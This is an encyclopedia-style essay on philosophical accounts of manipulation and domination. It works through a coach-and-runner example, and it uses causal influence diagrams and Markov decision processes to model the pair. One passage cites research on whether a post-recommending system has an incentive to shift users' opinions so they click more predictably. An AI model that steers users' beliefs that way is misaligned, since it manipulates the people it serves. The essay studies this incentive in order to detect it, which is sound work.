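# Manipulation and Domination: Formal Accounts of One Agent's Influence over Another

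## Two agents, and the ways one can influence the other

One agent can accuse another of manipulation or domination. Manipulation is getting another agent to act, believe or want as one wishes, by means that seem to misuse that agent's way of making decisions. Domination is an unchecked power to interfere with another's choices, which an agent can hold for years without using. Moral philosophers have done most of the work on manipulation, and political philosophers most of the work on domination. Researchers in artificial intelligence have since added diagrams and formulas, partly to detect when a machine is steering its user.

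One agent influences another when what it does, or could do, makes a difference to what the other does, believes or wants. The first agent is the *influencer* and the second is the *target*. Influence in this broad sense is not objectionable in itself. A teacher who explains long division changes what a child believes, a grocer who cuts the price of pears changes what people buy, and friends change each other's tastes. It is hard to see how escaping all such influence would make anyone freer.

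People fear for their *autonomy*, which means governing their own choices by their own values and reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), everyone who governs herself is subject to influences she did not authorise, so a theory of autonomy has to distinguish the influences that undermine self-government from those that merely contribute to it. Philosophers disagree on how to do this. On "coherentist" accounts, a person governs herself when her motives fit her own point of view, wherever that point of view came from, so an addict who doesn't object to the addiction counts as autonomous. Other accounts also require that she be able to respond to reasons, or to revise her attitudes by reasoning about them. The difference matters most when the influencer has helped form the target's point of view.

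An *agent*, in the plainest sense, is one who acts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that also covers machines, in which agents are systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that blocks a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would sit there just the same if the pipe were wider. Because agents adapt in this way, one can influence them by changing what they expect their actions to bring about, whereas a rock can only be pushed.

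### A coach and a runner

A hypothetical runner and her coach can illustrate most of the distinctions. The runner races over 5,000 metres and tends to start too fast. The coach wants something from her, and his relationship to her differs across five versions of the example.

1. He shows her the true split times (her time for each lap) from her recent races and argues from them for a slower start. She can check the figures and the argument.
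2. He gets the slower start by hiding a rival's results. The rival is badly out of form, and if the runner knew it she would lead from the gun.
3. He wants her to stay with the 5,000 metres and not switch to the 1,500. He puts every 1,500-metre session at an hour when she is at work. He tells no lies and forbids nothing, but only one choice is practical.
4. He could drop her from the team at will, with no appeal. He never does, and never mentions it.
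5. She came to him running for pleasure. Over years of praise and attention he turns her into someone who runs for medals, and by the end she wants them as much as he does.

### Persuasion, coercion and what lies between

An *option* is one of the things a target could do in a given choice. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, treats a choice as a set of options that exclude one another and together cover everything open to the agent. He describes three ways to hinder a choice. The coach could remove an option by locking the track. He could replace it by attaching a penalty, so that "run the 1,500" becomes "run the 1,500 and lose the coach's goodwill", which is a different option as long as she minds the loss. Or he could misrepresent it, by lying about it or distorting how she sees it. All three are *interference*. A reward she can't refuse is interference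 even if she welcomes it, but one she is free to refuse is not, because it adds an option and leaves the original in place.

*Rational persuasion* offers the target reasons that it can assess for itself, as the coach does with the split times. *Coercion* uses threats or force that leave the target no acceptable alternative. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, compares a robber who demands Valerie's money or her life with a charity worker who gives her moral reasons to donate. Both want her money, but neither is manipulating her. Even the robber relies on her reasoning instead of bypassing it, since he gives her a consideration that he expects her to find irresistible.

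To threaten someone is to propose making them worse off than a *baseline*, which is what they would have done, wanted or been able to do without the influence. Accounts of influence repeatedly face the problem of choosing this baseline. Kiener, in *Coercion*, retells the standard puzzle, which Robert Nozick posed in 1969. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning says that he won't tomorrow, provided the slave now does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick let the slave's own preference between the two courses of events determine the baseline, which makes the proposal a threat. Critics objected to using the recipient's preference in this way.

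A related dispute is whether coercion has to be illegitimate. On some views, a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing the person he threatens, but on others he isn't, because the threat is legitimate. The same disagreement would arise over a coach who says "train or lose your place."

Much influence is neither persuasion nor coercion. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do X and not Y but has run out of arguments and will not use force. He might charm her, nag her, exaggerate the merits of X, make her feel guilty, make her doubt her own judgement, or let her see that he will sulk. People call all of these manipulation, but whether they are can depend on the details. If Y is seriously immoral, for example, making Tonya feel guilty about it may not be manipulative.

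As a working definition, *manipulation* is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that looks like a misuse of the target's decision-making. This leaves open what the misuse consists of, which theorists variously identify as damaged reasoning, trickery or pressure. The definition has to mention misuse because some harmless influence is also neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Todd's example is wearing cologne on a date. The wearer offers no argument and hopes to attract the other person, not to make them reflect, yet few would call this manipulation. Todd suspects that this is partly because wearing cologne takes no special knowledge of the other person's psychology, and partly because people who agree to a date know they may encounter such tactics.

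Not every deception is manipulation, either. Todd borrows a case from Joel Rudinow in which a man at a fork in the road sends travellers bound for Pinsk to Minsk instead. They have a grievance, but "manipulated" seems the wrong word, and Todd again points out that the man has no special knowledge of the people he deceives. The coach who hides the results is harder to rule out on that ground, because he picks out the one fact that he knows would set this runner off.

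Philosophers disagree even about the borders between the terms. Joseph Raz holds that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but perverts the way she reaches decisions. Pettit counts misrepresenting an option as one way of interfering with it. The hidden results therefore leave the runner's options unchanged on Raz's account but hinder her choice on Pettit's. The timetable is an example of *situational influence*, which changes the target's options, incentives or surroundings and need not affect her beliefs. Whether it can also be manipulation depends on the definition.

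### What counts as manipulation, and what is wrong with it

The *identification question* is how to tell which forms of influence are manipulative, and the *evaluation question* is when and why manipulation is wrong. An answer to one constrains the answer to the other, as two claims from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation show. If manipulation is every form of influence besides rational persuasion and coercion, and it is always wrong, whatever the consequences, then wearing cologne is wrong, and so is singing a team song before a race. Almost nobody will accept that, so either the definition is too broad or the condemnation is too strict.

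One could try to settle both questions together by defining manipulation as wrongful influence. Allen Wood objects that moral argument should point to facts that give us reason to condemn something, and this definition supplies only the verdict. If someone tells the runner that her coach manipulated her, meaning only that he influenced her wrongly, she doesn't learn what he did.

Most philosophers also deny that manipulation is always wrong. If Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an interrogator who plays on her feelings to find it, few would say that he should have refrained. There are two ways to explain why. If manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, it still counts against what Irving did, but the lives saved outweigh it, and he should have used an honest method if one had been available. If it is only *prima facie* wrong, the presumption against it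 lapses in a case like this, and he had no moral reason to prefer an honest method. Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because so much of it eases ordinary social life.

The target's welfare does not decide the matter either. Suppose the slower start spares the runner an injury. Hiding the results then did her good, but she may still resent it, much as people still object to well-meant official "nudges" after hearing that the nudges benefit them. Her resentment would be a mistake if hiding the results could wrong her only by harming her.

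### An act and a standing power

The coach who could drop the runner but never does has not done anything to her. If she has a complaint, it is about the power he has over her. Pettit borrows Isaiah Berlin's picture of a free choice as a set of open doors, and adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at his own discretion. Anyone who walks through a door then does so only because the doorkeeper allows it. Pettit calls this *standby* control. *Domination*, on the standard republican view, is being subject to another's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not that power is used.

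A power of this kind can shape behaviour without any act aimed at the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a boss who can fire an employee at will but has never threatened to. The employee has seen him fire others, though, and does whatever he says. Similarly, a runner who has seen teammates dropped from the squad may well stop asking questions about the training plan. Marilyn Friedman, however, proposes reserving the word "domination" for actual or attempted interference, because the mere capacity to interfere is so common. Caregivers and strong people have it, for instance.

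One agent can also influence another without holding standing power over them. A teenager who nags her parents for a new phone is using a tactic that appears on most lists of manipulation, though her parents hold nearly all the power in the house. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, argues for a more contested case. A mugger in a park points a gun at a passer-by. This is certainly interference, and Pettit counts it as domination too, but Gädeke sees a dilemma in that. If the capacity to point the gun is enough for domination, the mugger also dominates a sunbather he has merely noticed on the grass. If he has to point it, domination is no longer distinct from interference. She therefore reserves the word "domination" for capacities that laws or social norms sustain, like a slaveholder's. On her account the mugger does not dominate the passer-by, because he has only an opportunity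 to interfere.

Some such restriction on what counts as a standing power is necessary if there is to be manipulation without domination. Pettit lists misrepresentation as a hindrance, so anyone skilled at persuasion has some capacity to interfere with gullible people. If every such capacity counted as a standing power, every successful liar would dominate the people he lies to.

The two complaints also need different remedies. The coach who hid the results can admit it and stop. If the republicans are right, the coach with the power to drop her can't resolve her complaint by promising to use that power kindly, because her place would still depend on his goodwill. She needs a selection rule or an appeals panel that he does not control.

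### Two ways to model the pair

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of a decision problem. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams in *Agent Incentives* to study, among other things, whether a system that recommends posts has an incentive to shift its users' opinions so that they click more predictably. The graph has three kinds of node: decisions, utilities (what the agent tries to maximise), and chance variables for everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that one thing affects another, while an arrow into a decision means that the agent knows that thing when it chooses. In the runner's diagram, the decision is her opening pace and the utility is how well she finishes. Her rival's form affects both the utility and the published results. An arrow runs from the results to her decision, and hiding the results deletes it.

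Suppose the rival is out of form half the time. Leading from the start is worth 3 to the runner if the rival is out of form and 0 if not, while sitting in the pack is worth 2 either way. If she sees the results, she leads only when the rival is out of form, and averages (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. Without them, always leading would average 1.5, so she sits in the pack for 2, which gives the coach his slow start. Everitt and colleagues call an observation *material* when deleting its arrow lowers the best expected utility the agent can reach. The results are material here because deleting their arrow lowers hers from 2.5 to 2.

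That diagram contains one decision-maker. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) extends the method to several agents, each with its own decisions and payoffs, so the coach can have nodes too. Kenton and colleagues, who use the same kind of graph, distinguish changes that agents know about before they settle their policies from changes that come too late for them to adapt. For example, the runner can plan around a timetable she has seen but not around results she doesn't know are missing.

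A *Markov decision process* suits a runner's season better than a single race. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as having five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The runner's state might be her fitness and whether she is on the team, and her actions might be a hard session or a day's rest. A hard session might have a 90% chance of making her fitter and a 10% chance of injuring her. With a discount factor of 0.9, a medal worth 10 five steps from now counts for 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, today. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) represents such processes as causal influence diagrams, so the same season can be modeled in either form.

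The coach's methods affect different parts of the model. The timetable reduces the actions the runner can take in practice, and the hidden results keep part of the state from her. The years of medal talk change her reward function, and the model has no neutral reward for judging whether she is better off. The coach's power to drop her is harder to represent if he never uses it. The probability that he moves her from "on the team" to "off the team" is then zero, just as it would be if he had no such power, so her process is the same in both cases. To capture the difference, the modeller has to specify what the coach could do as well as what he does.

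## Manipulation as damage to the target's reasoning

If manipulation misuses the way a target makes decisions, the target's reasoning is the obvious place to look for the misuse, and most definitions focus on it. Some philosophers hold that manipulative influence bypasses the target's reasoning, others that it gives that reasoning faulty input, and others that it works by pressure. Each view fits some cases very well, but critics have found counterexamples to each.

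### Going round the target's reasoning

On the simplest view, manipulation is influence that bypasses the target's capacity to deliberate. The motivating example is subliminal advertising as people commonly imagine it, in which a message to drink Coke flashes on a screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and people in the audience buy a Coke without considering whether they want one. Such advertising probably doesn't work this way, but if it did, it would be a clear case of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, however, that bypassing is too narrow as a general definition. None of the tactics that Irving might try on Tonya stops her from deliberating. If he exaggerates the merits of X, she still deliberates, with the exaggeration as one of her premises.

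On a more modest version, a manipulative influence only has to escape the target's notice. The political theorist Alan Ware gave an early definition of this kind in 1981, which Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, breaks into four conditions. A manipulates B if:

1. A's intervention changes B's tastes or values, or what B chooses, or B's reasons for choosing it;
2. A restricts or "structures" B's alternatives so that B is likelier to choose as A wishes;
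3. B does not know about, or does not understand, A's effect on the choice; and
4. people would normally hold a moral agent in A's position responsible for the results.

A can structure B's alternatives without removing any of them, as in Ware's example of withholding information. Writing about online manipulation in 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation more briefly as hidden influence, which the target is not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of.

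These definitions suit misdirection and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement), which tend to fail once the target sees what is going on. They are much less suited to tactics that work in the open. Barnhill, in *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, describes a father who thinks his daughter Janice should save her money instead of going to Brazil. He spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice may know what he is doing and still feel guilty. Gorin, in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, describes two colleagues competing for a promotion, one of whom is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, without lying to her or hiding what he is after. At a stressful moment she gives in, starts missing work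 and loses the promotion.

Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield have proposed definitions on which, roughly, the influencer has to hide only his intention. These fit another of Gorin's cases, in which Carlos tells his boss at a party that her restructuring of the company was brilliant. He believes it, but he would have said it anyway, because his last performance review went badly and he wants her to like him. She hears the compliment without seeing its purpose. But the colleague with the drinks conceals no purpose, and neither does a teenager who nags for a phone. Whitfield replies that the influencer needs only to be able to deny his intention plausibly, but nagging doesn't seem to depend on deniability. These open cases support Barnhill's conclusion that people who manipulate often prefer to do it covertly because it works better, but that covertness isn't what defines manipulation.

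### Influence by something other than reasons

Joseph Raz's remark that manipulation perverts the way a person reaches decisions suggests a different definition, on which manipulation means bringing non-rational influences into the target's deliberation, whether or not she notices them. This definition covers guilt trips and open temptation, but it also covers many things that nobody minds. A photograph of a diseased lung can frighten a smoker who already knew all the facts, and it isn't obviously manipulative. An applicant who wears a suit to an interview makes a good impression, though the suit is poor evidence of what he is usually like.

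Cohen (2025) takes the objection further in *An Elusive Concept*. "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a sneer, depending on the speaker's tone, and tone is not a reason the listener can assess. If every influence of that sort were manipulative, all conversation would be manipulative.

A broader notion of reason could count fitting emotions as rational. The photograph would then persuade the smoker rationally, because her fear is a proper response to a real danger. But this approach requires an account of which emotions are fitting, which is close to what a definition of manipulation was meant to provide.

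### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares the target's mind to a machine with levers for belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and they should occupy the target's attention only if they are relevant. Desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters most in it. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting.

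Deception is then only one kind of manipulation. According to a well-known story, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and he ended up lecturing from the hallway. If they really conditioned him, they gave him a desire to move without giving him any belief that he had reason to. Sulking works on the emotions. Suppose Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing restaurants, and Hansel sulks on Gretel's turn to get his way. She already knew what he wanted, so the sulk gives her no new information. It makes her give his preference too much weight on an evening when hers ought to count for more.

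On this account, the same technique can be manipulative or harmless, depending on the direction in which the influencer tries to move the lever. Noggle calls it non-rational counselling when someone describes starving children vividly so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight. Barnhill tests the idea on pairs of cases. Suppose Janice has embezzled from her employer, and her father spends the weekend telling her that it was wrong, until guilt makes her return the money. He also relied on guilt over Brazil, but here the guilt is appropriate. In another pair, a seller who bakes cookies before showing a house manipulates the buyers because the smell is a poor reason to buy a house, but it is a good reason to buy a cookie, so a baker who puts cookies in an open window does not manipulate customers.

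Claudia Mills defines manipulation more narrowly, as knowingly offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. This definition fits a dishonest political argument, but not the seller with the cookies or Skinner's students, because they don't offer reasons at all.

Barnhill thinks Noggle's definition is too broad. If Janice's father secretly drugged her to make her agreeable, Barnhill would not call it manipulation, so she requires the influence on beliefs, desires or emotions to be direct, a word she admits is imprecise. She also excludes lies and simple intimidation. Finally, she requires that the target fall short in ways that are typically against her interests, or that are likely to be so in the circumstances. She adds this condition because of a fictional case in which an adviser tells a president that decisions that look tough will get him re-elected, and the president goes on to invade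 a country. The president is far more self-interested than he should be, and the adviser knows it, but the adviser seems only to have informed him. The word "typically" lets her include a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine, because letting a flirtation decide such a matter usually isn't good for the patient, even though the medicine is.

Peer pressure is a standard example of manipulation, but it is harder for all the trickery accounts to explain. Suppose some teenagers tell a friend that they will drop him unless he smokes. They mean it, he believes them, and he is afraid of losing them. His belief is true and relevant, and his fear suits the situation, so it is hard to say which of his mental states is faulty.

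Cohen objects with a case that involves neither pressure nor false belief. Daphne wants Gabby to choose D and not A, and Gabby doesn't mind which. Unwilling to leave it to chance, Daphne gives Gabby sensible arguments for B, then for C once Gabby has settled on B, and finally for D. Gabby reasons well at every step and ends up with something she was content to choose anyway, but Cohen thinks Daphne has manipulated her. A defender of Noggle could reply that Daphne's plan was itself a relevant fact, which she kept from Gabby. But that reply may imply that any salesman who keeps his sales plan to himself is manipulative.

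Cohen also denies that trickery is enough for manipulation. A grumpy man who knows the way to the market tells a passer-by "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. This lie is manipulative on Noggle's account, but Cohen disagrees because telling it takes no understanding of the passer-by. Todd found the same kind of understanding missing in the man who sends travellers to Minsk.

### Faulty by whose standard?

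A belief or emotion could be faulty by the influencer's standards, by the target's, or objectively. Noggle chooses the influencer's standards, partly to keep manipulation parallel to lying. A person who says what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. Likewise, a person who tries to lead someone astray acts manipulatively even if, by luck, he leads her right. Noggle also argues that a rule against manipulation is of little use to people who can't tell whether they are breaking it, and an influencer can always consult his own view of what the target ought to believe and feel.

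A drawback of Noggle's account is that it implies sincere people never manipulate. Noggle accepts that a racist who stirs up racial fears he thinks are justified is not acting manipulatively, and criticises him for his racism instead. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which the racist could be manipulative despite his sincerity. But a doctor who honestly alarms a patient over a mistaken test result also induces a fear that the facts don't support, so an objective account needs a further condition to excuse her. Noggle also doubts that there is an objective standard for emotions, since reasonable people disagree about whether something calls for anger or mere annoyance.

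The target's own standard is no better. The influencer may not know what it is, or he may have shaped it himself. For example, the runner whose coach taught her to love medals sees nothing wrong with loving them.

The influencer's standard suits the question of whether he acted badly, and Noggle says that the basic notion in his account is acting manipulatively, as opposed to what happens to the target. But that standard is a poor measure of damage to the target's reasoning, because a sincere racist can leave his listeners as frightened and mistaken as a cynical one can. A measure of that damage has to be at least partly independent of what the influencer believes.

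### Pressure

Peer pressure and nagging are the central cases for philosophers who think of manipulation as pressure. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced that he should take a drug but agrees because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. He could refuse, though it would be awkward. They place such cases between rational persuasion and coercion, which suggests a scale on which persuasion involves no pressure, manipulation some, and coercion the most. Most writers who discuss manipulative pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Someone who manipulates others by listing his favoured option first, for example, puts no pressure on them.

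Pressure short of coercion may not even be sufficient for manipulation. In another of Barnhill's cases, two strangers grab the same coat at a clearance sale, and one of them glares and says, "Let it go, or you'll be sorry!" The other doesn't expect violence but lets go anyway. Barnhill calls this intimidation, not manipulation.

The amount of pressure does not reliably separate manipulation from coercion either. Cohen imagines a gang member who threatens to beat a man up unless the man hands over his shoes, and a rich man who enjoys toying with people and offers a million dollars for them. The offer may well be harder to resist than the threat, but people would call the threat coercive and the offer manipulative.

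### Either trickery or pressure

A definition can cover both kinds of case by joining them with "or". In 1978, Joel Rudinow first defined an attempt to manipulate as an attempt to influence someone's behaviour through deception, through pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when it is aimed at a weakness that the influencer expects will make the target unable to resist. His final definition therefore mentions only deception and playing on a weakness.

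In one of his examples, which Barnhill retells, a husband is about to leave for his weekly poker game. His wife, who hasn't had an evening with him for two weeks, tries to seduce him. He accuses her of trying to manipulate him into staying home, and she immediately admits it. She doesn't deceive him about anything, but she is playing on what she takes to be a weakness.

Rudinow's definition covers more of the standard examples than a definition based on trickery or pressure alone. But it doesn't explain why deceiving people and playing on their weaknesses should be the same kind of act. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation belongs partly to deception and partly to coercion. Yet manipulation can involve only one of these, as in peer pressure without lies or misdirection without pressure. Perhaps the word "manipulation" covers two different kinds of act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of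 Philosophy recommends accepting that only reluctantly, after a real effort to find something they have in common.

### Manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake

Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, argues that trickery and manipulative pressure both involve a mistake by the target. He claims that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts *akratically*, choosing through weakness of will something that she herself judges to be worse. His 2025 book develops this into the Mistake Account, which holds that manipulation is influence that operates by inducing a mistake. The mistake is a faulty mental state in trickery and an akratic choice in manipulative pressure.

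Suppose that doing Y is worth 10 to Tonya and doing X is worth 5. If she does Y, Irving will sulk, which makes Y worth 2 less to her. Y is still better, by 8 to 5, so if she does X to avoid the sulk, she is making a mistake, and Irving's pressure is manipulative. If the sulk made Y worth 7 less, Y would be worth only 3 and giving in would be sensible. Irving would then have changed which option was best for her, and on the Mistake Account his pressure would not be manipulative.

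Cohen doubts that giving in to manipulative pressure is always a mistake. In Barnhill's example, a couple are disagreeing about whether to go camping when one parent asks the children who wants to go, and they cheer. The other parent now judges, correctly, that going is better than disappointing them. This looks like manipulation by pressure, but giving in is rational. Noggle could set the case aside, as Barnhill does, as influence on the situation and not on the person. He drew a similar line in 1996, comparing influence on the situation to herding cattle and influence on the person to driving a car. Cohen replies that the two blend into each other, and that Noggle's later work counts some situational influence as manipulation.

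Cohen's other example is harder to dismiss. A woman who struggles to make final decisions is wavering between two options, although one is clearly better by her own standards and she would eventually choose it. A friend who fears that she will miss her chance badgers her until she shouts that she'll take the better option. The badgering irritates her without changing her options, and she makes the right choice. Her only possible mistake is her reason for choosing, which was to stop the badgering.

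### Failing to track reasons

Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and he denies that it must damage the target's reasoning. In one of his cases, Jacques believes in God and thinks that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the most powerful arguments he can find against God's existence. Jacques, whose rational capacities work properly throughout, thinks the arguments over, accepts them and kills himself.

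Cohen gives Gorin's definition in full. The influencer manipulates the target into doing something if he deliberately and non-coercively influences her to do it, and one of the following is true:

1. He believes that she lacks sufficient reason to do it.
2. He believes that she has sufficient reason, but this isn't what motivates him.
3. Her having sufficient reason does motivate him, but he deliberately gets her to act on some other reason.
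4. He uses means that don't reliably track reasons, such as background music known for its effect on her.

James meets the first condition if he thinks that Jacques lacks a good reason to die. He meets the second if he thinks that Jacques has one, because James's motive is the money.

Cohen objects that the fourth condition would make it manipulative to encourage a colleague with a friendly pat on the shoulder. He also finds the conditions about motives too blunt. In one example, Dina asks David whether she should go to a party, and he truthfully tells her that she would meet useful people there, while hoping that she will bring a friend he wants to date. Cohen does not think this is manipulation, but he thinks it would be if David sought Dina out to tell her the same thing, knowing that she is interested in him. The difference depends on who began the conversation and on what Dina feels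 for David, and Gorin's conditions cover neither. Difficulties like this lead Cohen to doubt that any definition will succeed.

Massimo Renzo's 2025 definition again focuses on the target's reasoning. He holds that manipulating people means intentionally interfering with their efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for action, in order to make them fall short. They can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. The second possibility covers the badgered friend, if the badgerer meant her to choose for that reason. Renzo also stresses that the influencer exploits the target's agency rather than bypassing it. For instance, a father's guilt trip works only on a daughter who cares how her parents feel.

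The main difficulty for both Gorin and Renzo is that "reasons" is ambiguous. The president in Barnhill's example has a self-interested reason to look tough and a moral reason not to invade. An adviser who talks only about the election helps him respond to the first reason but leads him to neglect the second. Whether the adviser is interfering with the president's response to his reasons depends on which reasons count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that accounts of this kind are difficult to evaluate until someone settles this.

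### The coach who hides the results

Suppose the coach who hides the rival's results knows they bear on the runner's tactics. He says nothing false and puts no pressure on her, and she has no idea he is hiding anything. The definitions differ on whether he manipulates her.

| Account | Does he manipulate her? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing deliberation | No | She thinks her tactics through as usual. |
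| Covert influence (Ware) | Yes | He withholds information, and she doesn't know that this affects her choice. |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Usually | He does not if she could easily discover what he is doing. |
| Non-rational influence | Probably not | He takes a fact away from her deliberation and adds nothing non-rational to it. |
| Trickery (Noggle) | Yes | He deliberately omits something relevant. |
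| Disguised bad reasons (Mills) | No | He would have to argue for the slow start as well. |
| Trickery against the target's interests (Barnhill) | Probably | Ignorance of a rival's form typically harms a runner, though hiding results may not be "direct" influence. |
| Pressure | No | He applies none. |
| Deception or playing on a weakness (Rudinow) | Yes, if hiding the results is deception | He plays on no obvious weakness. |
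| Mistake (Noggle) | Yes | She decides without a relevant truth. |
| Failing to track reasons (Gorin) | Yes | He believes that she has better reason to lead. |
| Interfering with responses to reasons (Renzo) | Depends on what "reasons" means | Her evidence and the facts favour different tactics. |

The last row is uncertain because the runner responds correctly to the reasons her evidence gives her. Without the results, sitting in the pack is the better choice for her. The coach has therefore made her fall short only if her reasons include facts she doesn't know, or if responding to reasons includes finding out what those reasons are.

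The coach might instead sincerely believe that a slow start is best for her whatever the rival's form, and that the results would only distract her. He would then no longer be manipulating her by Noggle's 1996 standard, because he wouldn't be trying to hide anything he considers relevant from her. But he would still be manipulating her by Gorin's third condition, since he wants her to start slowly because it suits her, yet gets her to do it out of respect for a rival who is in no shape to beat her.

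## Manipulation as a fault in the influencer

Even if liars and nags do different things to their targets, they may share a fault in how they approach other people. Several philosophers have tried to define manipulation by that fault.

### Too much steering

In *Manipulativeness*, Baron describes manipulativeness as a character trait, following Aristotle's view that a virtue is a mean between two extremes. The virtue here concerns how much one tries to influence other people, as well as whom, when, how and for what ends. Manipulative people go too far, while people at the other extreme do too little, such as a host who lets a drunk guest drive home.

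This explains why nagging and lying seem to belong together, since both can come from being too eager to steer others. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for herself and has made it clear that she doesn't want to hear them. For example, a coach might send a runner a new analysis of her pacing every evening after she has asked him to stop. He tries too hard to influence her, but that makes him a pest rather than a manipulator. Coercion is also excessive steering, so excess alone can't distinguish manipulation from coercion.

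Baron could reply that she set out to understand a trait, not to define an act. Defining the act requires a more specific account of the influencer's attitude.

### Indifference to revealing reasons

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, proposes such a definition. An influencer acts manipulatively if and only if:

1. he aims to get the target to do, think or feel something by some method; and
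2. he disregards whether that method reveals to the target whatever reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, holds that the second condition is met when the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the influencer's choice of means. He had earlier called manipulation "careless" influence but dropped the word because it made manipulators sound lazy. Iago, for example, plans Othello's ruin with great care and is indifferent only to whether Othello has any reason to suspect Desdemona, so long as he suspects her. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* compares this indifference with bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech that shows no concern for the truth.

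Roughly, influence is manipulative if the influencer would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons to the target. An influencer can therefore care whether the target has good reasons and still manipulate. A parent who tricks a small child into taking medicine knows that the child has a reason to take it, but chooses the trick because it works. Klenk counts this as manipulative, though he suspects that parents are often permitted to do such things.

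Klenk focuses on the influencer partly because of a problem with defining manipulation as hidden influence. Suppose a car salesman tells a buyer to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in the car, and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation has to be hidden, the buyer has prevented it by noticing the tactic. Klenk objects that what the salesman did shouldn't depend on how the buyer reacts, and he worries that such a view makes targets responsible for preventing manipulation. A defender could answer that the salesman tried and failed to manipulate the buyer, which is a natural way to describe the case.

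On Klenk's account, people can act manipulatively even when they offer good reasons, if they don't care that the reasons are good. Klenk thinks this is true of the politician in Gorin's example, who uses rational arguments only because she thinks they are the best way to win, and who would switch to other tactics if they worked better. But she does aim to reveal reasons, as a means of getting votes. To count her as manipulative, Klenk has to require that revealing reasons be more than a means to something else. Barristers and fundraisers who choose sound arguments because they work would then be acting manipulatively too.

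Klenk accepts that his definition covers a great many economic transactions and perhaps coercion. He replies that calling an act manipulative, in his sense, does not yet criticise it. This makes the definition less useful to someone with a grievance. If the runner learns that her coach manipulated her in Klenk's sense, she still doesn't know whether she has grounds for complaint.

A deceiver who cares about his target tests Klenk's definition in a different way. In Cohen's example, Michael advises Rachel to take a master's degree because the job market is bad. The advice is excellent, and he gives it for that reason. He plans to take a master's himself, but Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he keeps a straight face and an unenthusiastic voice to stop her guessing his plans. Cohen thinks this is manipulative. It seems not to be under Klenk's definition, because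 Michael chose the flat voice so that Rachel would consider the reasons fairly. If he had invented a job offer for graduates to get her to enrol, he would count as manipulative under the definition however much he cared about her.

### Influencers with terrible standards

If an account of manipulation considers only the influencer, its verdicts depend on his outlook, which may be very bad. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, raises this problem for Noggle's 1996 account, which uses the influencer's own standards to decide what leads a target astray. Werner imagines a racist school principal who speaks with elaborate condescension to a student from an oppressed group. The principal thinks it ideal for her to fear his own group and to obey without thinking. On Noggle's account, he isn't manipulating her even if he is deliberately interfering with her ability to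 think, because he is moving her towards what he considers ideal for her.

Werner's more extreme character, Egon, is convinced that other people are in their ideal state whenever they serve his interests. Egon lies and plays on people's feelings whenever it helps him, but on Noggle's account this is never manipulative. More generally, the more selfishness distorts an influencer's view of what is good for others, the less likely he is to count as a manipulator, which is the opposite of what one would expect. The account also wrongly classifies some of Egon's honesty as manipulation. If he briefly feels sympathy for someone and tells her a truth that is inconvenient for him, he is leading her away from what he considers her ideal state.

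Noggle could accept some odd verdicts about a character as strange as Egon, but Werner also argues that the account gives too little guidance to ordinary people who want to avoid manipulating anyone. Noggle admits that outsiders can hardly tell when someone is acting manipulatively, and suggests getting people to examine their own intentions. If the coach tries this, he has to ask what he considers ideal for the runner. If he imagines himself in her place but keeps his own love of medals, he is hardly thinking about her. If he takes on all her values, he is no longer using his own standards. Noggle doesn't specify how far the coach should adopt her values.

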